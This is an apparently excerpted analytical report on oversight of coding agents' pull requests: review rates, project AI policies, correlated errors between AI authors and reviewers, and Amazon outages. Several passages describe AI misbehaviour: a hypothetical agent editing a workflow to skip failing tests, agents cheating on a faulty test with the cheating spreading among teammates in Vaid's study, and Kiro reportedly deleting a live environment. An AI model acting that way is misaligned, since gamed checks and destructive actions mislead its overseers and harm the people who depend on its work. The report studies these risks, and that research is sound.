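Chung and Hassan, whose work Manji drew on at Bashi, studied the 29,585 of these pull requests that had been merged or closed. Automated accounts made 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. Of those 54, 21 had no recorded human review, so agents merged at most 21 pull requests on their own authority, about 0.09% of all merges.

The study calls whoever merged a change its "approver", which suggests more scrutiny than the records show. Of the pull requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, 76.5% were merged without a review or a request for one. The figure was 37.6% for Claude Code and 34.6% for Cursor. By contrast, 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests entered review, but the study counted a pull request as entering review even if a review was only requested.

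These differences may reflect the projects more than the agents. In 34 projects where Chung and Hassan compared the agents side by side, the differences partly reversed. Chung and Hassan also couldn't check which projects required a review, because GitHub shows a repository's branch protection rules only to people with administrative access, so a merge without review may have followed the project's rules or bypassed them.

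### How many had a recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews on 33,596 agent pull requests from the same collection.

| Who left a review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only AI systems | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI systems | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% |

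In total, 84% of the pull requests had no visible human participation. This count includes pull requests that never merged, so it isn't a rate of unreviewed merging. Duma and colleagues also treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, though someone may have approved it silently. Silent approval could be common, given the share of approvals without comment in the study Voss cited. However, some of the human participation was limited. More than a quarter of people's comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing style check.

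In projects where the data allow a comparison, people took part in agents' pull requests about as often as in human ones (30.1% of 9,616 and 30.8% of 5,574, respectively). Among pull requests that were reviewed, people were the only reviewers for 25% of those written by humans and 8% of those written by agents, because AI reviewers joined in more often on agents' work.

The remaining agent pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the data. By subtraction, people took part in only about 10% of these agent pull requests. The 84% figure therefore depends heavily on which projects use agents. Some of these projects may have only one active maintainer, who has no colleague to ask for a review.

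*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. It found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen, and that comments per line were far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents. This suggests that review is getting thinner, but comments per line can also fall simply because agents write longer changes. A drop in the share of changes that people review would be stronger evidence.

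### How both findings can be true

Chung and Hassan's result seems to conflict with that of Duma and colleagues, even though they studied almost the same pull requests. The results differ because one study recorded which account merged a change and the other recorded who had left a review on it, and a person can merge a change without leaving a review.

| What happened to an agent's pull request | Chung and Hassan's record | Duma and colleagues' record |
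|---|---|---|
| A maintainer merges it without a word | Human merge | No review |
| An AI reviewer comments, then a maintainer merges it | Human merge | AI-only review |
| A colleague comments and approves, then a bot merges it | Automated merge | Human review |
| A bot merges it once the tests pass | Automated merge | No review |

The first two rows are common and the last two are rare.

Suppose Kim, from the online shop, also maintains a small public project and asks Codex to fix a bug in it. She reads the diff in Codex, opens the pull request and merges it. Another maintainer does the same without reading the diff. GitHub's records of the two merges look identical. This is especially likely with Codex, because a person's account made the first commit in at least 95.6% of its pull requests, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. Such a merge lacks a second person's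 agreement, but somebody may still have read the code.

A company can block merges that no person has reviewed, and one that sells to banks has to satisfy auditors, unlike most volunteer projects. But companies can also turn the block off or let an AI's approval count as the review. The rate of merges without human review in public projects is therefore a poor guide to the rate inside companies, which could be higher or lower.

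### Changes that also touch deployment files

Some files control how a project tests, packages and releases its software. A mistake in one can affect every later change, so maintainers might be expected to review an agent's edits to these files more carefully. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, tested this using AIDev and a second collection, MOSAIC-3M, which also contains pull requests by people. They included only pull requests opened by people or agents in June or July 2025 and merged by the end of August.

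About 4.5% of the agents' merged changes touched both application code and deployment files. Soualhi and Suleiman paired these with changes to application code alone. Both changes in a pair came from the same agent and affected a similar number of application files in a similar kind of project. They called a merge *silent* if nobody but the author and bots had commented on or reviewed the change.

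| Authors and collection | Pairs | Silent merges, application code only | Silent merges, application and deployment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Changes to deployment files didn't reliably get more attention than other changes. They were associated with slightly fewer silent merges in the larger collection and with more in the smaller one, though the difference in the smaller one narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap between agents and people is clearer. In MOSAIC-3M, 45 of the agents' 80 changes to deployment files merged silently, compared with 15 of the people's 79.

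Half of the silent merges of agents' mixed changes happened within about half an hour, while mixed changes that people reviewed took a median of 16 hours to merge in one collection and 50 hours in the other. Someone could read a small change in half an hour, so a fast merge doesn't prove that nobody read it.

Most of the unreviewed merges may have been maintainers accepting their own agents' work. To check, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 merged pull requests of all kinds from accounts with no formal role in the project. People reviewed 82.7% of those by human authors and 63.6% of those by agents, a gap of 19 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a 63.7% reduction in the *odds* of review, sounds larger but describes much the same gap. This doesn't fully settle the question, because an agent's bot account may have no formal role even when a maintainer requested the change. Soualhi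 and Suleiman don't explain how they handled that case.

The overall rate of silent merging also depends heavily on Codex. In AIDev, 79.3% of all the agents' merges were silent, and Codex accounted for 90.2% of the silent ones. Without Codex, the rate falls to roughly 35%. That figure mostly describes Copilot, Cursor and Devin, because nearly all of Claude Code's changes are missing from this part of the data. In MOSAIC-3M, where Codex is much less common, 49% of the agents' merges were silent.

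Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. These merged less often and took longer than agents' other pull requests, which suggests that maintainers were more cautious with them, although a long wait can also mean that nobody got around to the change.

Reviewers also report being stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. The share who would block approval while they still had doubts rose from 19.4% to 43.9%. These findings are consistent with the silent merges, because reviewers' standards don't affect changes that nobody reviews.

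### When a change rewrites its own check

A maintainer who merges without reading may be relying on the tests. This is reasonable for many small fixes, but much less so when the pull request also changes how the tests run.

Suppose an agent moves the shop's receipts code to a newer version of its programming language and has to edit the workflow file that runs the tests. The refund tests then fail, so the agent edits the workflow again to skip the folder containing them. GitHub runs the edited workflow, the remaining tests pass, and a green tick appears next to the required check. The check has the same name as before, so a maintainer who looks only at the tick can't tell that it now runs fewer tests.

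The tick still shows that the remaining tests passed, but not that the agent was right to leave out the others, because the agent decided what the check would measure. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by submitting a change that makes the test system run malicious code, which security specialists call *poisoned pipeline execution*.

The problem could arise often among the mixed changes that Soualhi and Suleiman studied, because between 72% and 77% of the agents' mixed changes edited the files that run tests and releases. Soualhi and Suleiman argue that a passing check then gives "zero independent assurance". That goes too far, because an edit might only add a new test, and other checks may be unaffected. The study shows that agents had the opportunity to weaken tests and that people often left no sign of having reviewed the changes, but Soualhi and Suleiman didn't examine whether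 any of the edits weakened a test.

GitHub lets a team specify which app must report a required check, but this doesn't help here because the edited workflow reports through the same app as the original. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring approval from a human other than the author for any change to workflow files, and turning off auto-merge for those changes. The online shop's code-owner rule for these files requires such approval. A team could also run the main branch's version of the tests on the new code, which would have revealed the refund failures.

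### The rules projects have written

Open-source projects have begun to write down what they expect from people who use AI. For *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli searched 2,000 of the most popular GitHub projects and found AI policies in 245, about one in eight. They added 36 policies from other well-known projects and organizations and classified all 281.

| What the policy states | Share of 281 policies |
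|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier count of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI, so projects don't seem to be turning against it. The policies' aims include protecting maintainers' limited attention, keeping people accountable and preserving ways for newcomers to learn, according to *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026).

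These policies mainly require human involvement from the contributor, who must understand the change, test it and be able to explain it. Rust Analyzer, a tool for programmers who use Rust, requires "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI". That person can be the contributor, so a project could fully enforce such a rule and still merge every change without a second person reading it.

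Some projects go further and ban agents that work without supervision. Hora and colleagues found 26 such bans, which is 13.8% of the 188 measures they counted against low-quality AI contributions and about 9% of all 281 policies. The test framework Vitest has a milder rule. Its maintainers label pull requests that seem fully automated, and these close after three days unless a person responds.

The policies cover AI reviewers much less. More than a quarter forbid AI in a project's communication, which can include review comments, but Hora and colleagues' classification has no category for whether an AI approval may count toward a merge. At least two projects have recently added rules on AI-written reviews.

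Disclosure rules vary widely between projects, which affects what researchers can count. RustPython wants contributors to name the tool in both the pull request and the commit message. Requests, a popular Python library, allows AI but tells contributors to remove any tag that names an AI system as co-author. Debian does not require disclosure (Help Net Security, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). Studies may therefore count an agent's untagged change as human. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that turned out to come from bots or agents, but they could catch only those that left a trace. If hidden agent work gets less review than human work, counting it as human makes the difference in review between agents and people look smaller than it is.

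Of the 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora and colleagues traced, 84 date from 2026, after most of the merges in these studies. The merges without human review therefore don't show that projects ignore their own rules.

Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied 385 policies in *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (2026). Projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use and "richer review interaction", according to the summary of the results in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). This association doesn't establish that the policies caused either difference, though Hora and colleagues describe both as benefits of the policies. A project may write a policy because its maintainers have already started to examine AI contributions more closely. Richer interaction could mean that reviewers are catching more problems, or that they are spending more time asking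 contributors to fill in a disclosure form.

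## Experiments on shared blind spots between AI author and AI reviewer

More than a fifth of the agents' pull requests in those public projects had only AI reviewers. The value of such a review depends on which defects the reviewer misses. An AI reviewer could catch most bugs and still miss the kind that the AI author tends to write.

### What correlation does to a second review

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the defects in a set of changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they tend to miss the same defects, the share is higher. For two reviewers who each miss a share *p*:

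share missed by both = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

*r* is the correlation between the reviewers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same defects. With *p* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.5, both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28% of defects. One reviewer alone would miss 40%, so the second still helps, but the correlation halves the improvement from 24 percentage points to 12.

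Correlation matters even more when the reviewers are good. If two reviewers each missed 3.5% of defects, both would miss about one in 800 if their errors were independent, but about one in 55 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Some models already miss that few defects on narrow tasks. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, although the twelve also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

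The formula applies to two reviewers of the same change, not to an author and a reviewer, because the author has already made the mistake and only the reviewer's chance of missing it matters. A reviewer that misses 40% of defects in general might miss 70% of those in code written by an author with the same habits. A team would have to test the reviewer on that author's code to measure the actual rate.

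A model can also review its own code in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. This removes anything in the conversation that misled the model, but the reviewer has the same training as the author.

If two models tend to miss the same defects, that doesn't prove they use similar reasoning, since subtle defects are hard for any reviewer to spot. But defects that both models miss get through review whatever the reason, which matters to a team deciding how many reviewers to use.

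### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the second, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

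More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy, having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less independence than a team expects.

The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't go into the formula as a correlation of 0.6. The formula depends on how often the models are wrong together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges on a task other than code review, which made the nine worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

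For code, the best evidence comes from experiments on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and the output most of the programs agree on is used. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write a program for an imaginary missile-defense system, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

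In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They collected 48 programs, written in three programming languages by five agent systems, and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points are nearly in a line. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. A reviewer with the same misconception would probably approve the code.

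*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Mixing models helped, but their failures still overlapped heavily.

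### When the reviewer resembles the author

Both of those experiments tested how models write code. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models judge work like their own more leniently, using tasks outside programming. Nine models judged other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the study controlled for each model's real accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

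*Self-preference*, a model's tendency to favor its own output, is easy to overestimate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explains that a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. A fair test compares the model's rating of each answer with a reliable outside judgment of that answer.

A reviewer can make this kind of error without being biased. In the study by Kim and colleagues, AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they believed it too. Telling an AI reviewer to be stricter wouldn't necessarily help, because it would still be judging the code by a mistaken belief.

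Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested author-reviewer pairings directly on code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts and returned a final program for each draft, without being able to run code. Hidden tests checked whether the programs worked.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Passed before review | Passed after review |
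|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 83 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 106 | 96 |

Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failures but only three of its own ten (30%). This gap could reflect a blind spot, or those ten problems may have been hard, since GPT-5.5 also fixed only three of them. Ten failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

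The experiment is more informative about the reviewer's ability. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second reading. But when it reviewed the stronger model's code, it did more harm than good. In one case it replaced a working solution with a different method that failed. Xiang and colleagues required the reviewer to return a whole program, which may have encouraged rewriting. A reviewer that only comments can't break code this way, but an agent can still break it by following a mistaken comment.

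The largest dataset on AI systems reviewing AI code can't answer the question about blind spots. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, as when Copilot reviews Copilot, and 45,269 had a review from a different product. (Some had both.)

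Three of the four AI reviewers compared left 58–65% more comments per pull request, on average, on their own product's work than on other pull requests. If they were lenient toward that work, one would expect fewer comments. But the typical difference was small, a minority of pull requests with many comments produced most of the average difference, and the two groups of pull requests weren't matched for size or type. A reviewer that leaves more comments also hasn't necessarily found more of the real defects.

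The categories also refer to products rather than models or companies. Two products can run on the same model, and one product can use several models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they can't assess shared failures from their data because it identifies neither the models nor the actual defects.

### The same model in a fresh session

A fresh session should help for two reasons. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites research in which 14 openly available models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to be someone else's. A long conversation also contains the reasoning that led to the mistake, and the model may follow it again.

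To test this, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work, including ten pieces of code, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The scores below combine the share of planted errors found with the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything.

| Reviewer's situation | Score, all work | Score, code only |
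|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the work | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Fresh session, also sees the original request | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 31.9% |

Review in a fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the same session. Its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance, and the single review found slightly more of the planted errors (28.3%, against 27.1% for the fresh session).

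The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage over a single self-review. Song later discovered that in one self-review run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not have been the model's real output. Without that run, the advantage was no longer significant.

A fresh session is easy to start, and a second review seems more useful there than in the same conversation. However, the evidence that a fresh session removes blind spots is weak. If the reviewer doesn't see the original request, it also can't tell when tidy code does the wrong thing.

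### Adding a reviewer from another family

In a second experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers from other companies on the same work with the same planted errors. One fresh-session Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%).

GPT-5.4 may have helped the mixed pair mainly because it was a better reviewer than Claude, since it found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces of work where a fair comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

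The results for code were less favorable to review by a different model. Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored at most 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors but also reported more problems that didn't match any planted error. These scores are rough because the test used only ten pieces of code, all accompanied by Korean text, and a program decided which findings matched.

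Both reviewers missed 65 of the errors Song planted, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3, which is lower than in the opening example but still a problem.

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) reports a larger benefit from adding a second company's model. Over two months, a software team had two to four models review each piece of work separately, using eight model versions from five companies. A person then checked the findings against the code. The 18 reviews that Stone scored had 154 confirmed defects. One company's models found 33.6% of them on average, and two companies' models found 57.1%.

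Nearly all of the 154 defects behind these percentages were found by at least one model. A defect that every model missed is almost certainly not among them, so the study can't measure shared blind spots. Scoring Song's planted errors the same way shows how much difference this omission makes.

| Reviewer | Share of all 150 planted errors found | Share of the 85 errors that either found |
|---|---|---|
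| Claude, fresh session | 37% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 75% |
| Both | 57% | 100% |

The pair looks perfect in the last column because the calculation leaves out the 65 errors that both reviewers missed. The two also appear to complement each other completely, because each found all the remaining errors that the other missed. Stone acknowledges that defects missed by every model are invisible, but also suggests that the low overlap between models is consistent with uncorrelated errors. The data can't support that suggestion because they omit the shared misses that would count against it.

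Another problem is that coverage rose from 33.6% to 57.1% partly because the second company's models reviewed work that the first company's had not. The calculation counts a defect as missed even if a company's models never saw the code. Google's model, for example, reviewed work containing only 39 of the 154 defects. Most of the models found about half or more of the known defects in the work they did review.

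Of the 154 defects in the study, 87 were each found by only one model, so teams that rely on a single review miss real bugs. The study can't show that the second reviewer needs to come from another company, because nobody ran the same model twice on the same code.

### Cheating in teams of agents

The shared blind spots described so far come from training or from the difficulty of the task. Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another while they work.

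Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence given only to the teams, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Many software teams tell their agents something similar, and a merge gate that accepts whatever passes the tests implies the same thing.

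After the first round, agents could open a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had passed the tests. An agent could therefore see when a teammate's cheat had worked. Vaid presents the experiments as evidence that cheating spreads between agents.

Tests determined which code was accepted in this experiment, so it doesn't measure what happens when an AI reviewer approves a cheat. But coding agents routinely read a repository's existing code and past pull requests to learn its conventions. If an AI reviewer lets one bad workaround through, later agents and AI reviewers that consult the same history may treat it as a convention. Teams that review only a sample of merged changes should therefore remove a workaround when they find it and look for copies.

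### Monperrus's argument and the reply from correlation

Monperrus argues that agents have made human review unnecessary for most changes, because they can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team faster and more cheaply than people. Monperrus also considers human review of agents' code unworkable, because reviewers can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks right and passes the tests. On this view, as agents improve, they leave fewer defects that only a person would catch, while a person's time costs as much as before.

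The paper contains no new experiment. Its main evidence of progress is that the share of real software issues agents could resolve rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. That measures how well agents write fixes, and an agent that writes good fixes may not be good at reviewing work like its own.

Correlated errors weaken the claim that AI agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. If AI reviewers miss the same defects, adding more reviewers catches few of those that remain. Monperrus concedes that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. The proposed remedies are to require agreement among several independent agents, preferably using different models, and to use specialized models for security, while people still approve high-risk changes. The experiments on shared errors make it doubtful that such agents would be independent. Text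 inside a change can also mislead an AI reviewer, and the same text may mislead similar reviewers.

Requiring all reviewers to agree is better than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If every reviewer must approve a change, a single reviewer that spots a defect can block the change even when all the others are wrong. But any reviewer can also block a good change, and someone then has to decide who is right.

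The best answer to the objection about correlation is the experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus. Although the agents' programs often failed together, groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Some of this gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Still, the experiment showed that backups can be worth having even when they aren't independent.

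Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that people aren't fully independent either. The realistic alternative to a second AI reviewer is often a busy colleague who approves without reading. For a wrong label on a help page, two AI reviewers are probably better. The argument is weaker for the receipts code, where a mistake both reviewers share would affect every customer.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
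|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | A review without the author's conversation | The model has the same gaps in its knowledge |
| Another model family | Different training and often different findings | Both models believe the same wrong thing |
| Independently written tests | Evidence from running the code | Nobody tests the case that fails |
| Formal proof | Certainty about a stated property | The property is wrong or incomplete |
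| A person | Knowledge that isn't in the repository | The person doesn't read the change |

A team choosing a second model should look first at how well it reviews. Experiments by Song and by Xiang and colleagues both suggest that a weak model from another company is a poor substitute for a strong one. Among reviewers of similar quality, a model from a different family is the sensible choice because its findings overlap somewhat less. Anthropic says that giving each reviewer a narrow task avoids shared blind spots. This can make a model examine something more closely, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

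Tests depend less on a model's opinion because the code has to produce the right result, but they can miss failures on inputs they don't cover. All 48 programs in the missile-defense experiment had passed 200 random tests before the main trial, yet 21 later failed at least once. The shared mistake could make a program fail on 419 inputs in a million, and such a program has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A test with three points nearly in a line would probably have exposed the mistake immediately, but someone had to think of testing that case.

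It therefore matters who writes the tests and what they work from. Suppose the agent that fixes the online shop's receipts also rounds refunds to the nearest cent, which is wrong, and writes a test that expects the rounded amount. A colleague or a different model working from the finance department's rule, without seeing the agent's code, would write a test that the code fails.

A *formal proof* goes further by showing that code has a stated property for every permitted input. A conventional program checks the proof, so a persuasive but invalid argument from a model won't pass. But the shop could prove that its code always rounds to the nearest cent, and the code could still get refunds wrong. Some of the failures in the missile-defense experiment likewise came from an ambiguous specification. With a proof, the reviewer checks the statement of what the code should do instead of the code itself.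 That statement is usually shorter and easier for a person to check.

None of these experiments had people and models look for the same planted defects, so they don't show how much human and AI misses overlap. In the opening example, the first AI reviewer misses 40 of 100 defects, and a second AI reviewer, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, catches 12 of those 40. A person who finds only 35% of defects, but whose misses are independent of the AI's, would catch 14 of them. A team could therefore be wrong to replace its human reviewers just because an AI reviewer finds more bugs overall.

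A team can run this test itself by planting realistic defects in a set of changes, keeping the changes that its AI reviewer approves, and counting how many of the remaining defects a colleague and another model each find. The colleague should read each change before seeing the AI reviewer's summary, since they may not check code they have been told is correct.

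## Adoption mandates, the Amazon outages and disputed sign-off rules

Some engineers use coding agents partly because their employers expect it. The publicly known expectations are mostly about how much people use AI, and rules about who checks the results have tended to come later. At Amazon, those rules came after a series of outages, and the company disputes that one widely reported rule ever existed.

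### What employers ask for and what they count

Toby Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". In September 2026, he complained that some of them were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports both remarks. They show that employees can meet an expectation to use AI with work that someone else may then have to check.

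Microsoft measures AI use in more detail. An engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described internal dashboards that track AI use, the share of code that AI writes, and *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and produce. The engineer admitted to deliberately increasing token use (*tokenmaxxing*) to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". Microsoft also has a leaderboard, and its top 20 includes vice presidents who rarely write code.

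At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard, since taken down, that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use. Fortune (2026) reports that the total passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. An agent uses tokens every time it rereads a file, so the total doesn't measure how much code the workers produced or how much their reviewers had to read.

A team could score well on all these measures without anyone checking a line of code.

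### Amazon's target and the December disruption

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding tool that can act on its own, in July 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. The newspaper didn't mention Amazon adding reviewers or review time alongside the target.

It also reported a 13-hour disruption in mid-December to a system that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their costs. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they didn't need it.

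In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had asked about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It had already told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

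The two accounts are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and Kiro apparently chose it. An engineer with the same permissions might have made a smaller repair by hand, but tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion whether an engineer or Kiro chose it.

Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This suits the problem better than stricter code review would, because an agent that can delete a live environment can do so without opening a pull request. Kiro's request for authorization wouldn't involve a second person in the decision if it goes to the engineer who is using Kiro.

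Accounts of another incident are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two AWS outages, and three employees said that one involved an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

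### The March outages and the briefing note

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", which doesn't identify who or what wrote the code or who approved it.

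Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's systems, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on March 10. The briefing note, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI that didn't yet have settled safeguards. Treadwell added that junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted changes.

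According to Roytburg, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. They may have found it embarrassing or decided it was wrong.

Amazon disputed most of this in another public correction. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

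Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to. An "AI-assisted change" can include code that a person wrote on an AI tool's advice, so the note could be right even if AI wrote none of the code. The two sides may also have been counting different incidents. Amazon's correction covers outages "over the course of a week", while the note described a trend that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter. The note didn't specify the incidents, so nobody outside Amazon can check whether the trend was real.

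In its correction, Amazon also says that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", because the company's systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Last Week in AWS, a skeptical commentary on the company, mocks this distinction. Amazon's explanation may account for the size of the outage, but the engineer's error began with bad advice from an AI tool.

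Staff cuts are another disputed cause of the outages. Engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more incidents needing a rapid response each day. Amazon, which cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, denies that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

An outage can require several of these causes together. An engineer may have trusted bad advice because there was no time to check it, and the system may then have let a small error take down a large service. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the outage, so evidence for one cause doesn't rule out the others.

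Amazon sells Kiro to outside customers, so it has a commercial interest in blaming permissions. Employees who dislike the tools or fear more layoffs have reasons to blame AI or staff cuts. These accounts may still be accurate. The leaked note is better evidence of what Treadwell thought before the meeting than of what a full investigation would find.

### Whether the sign-off rule existed

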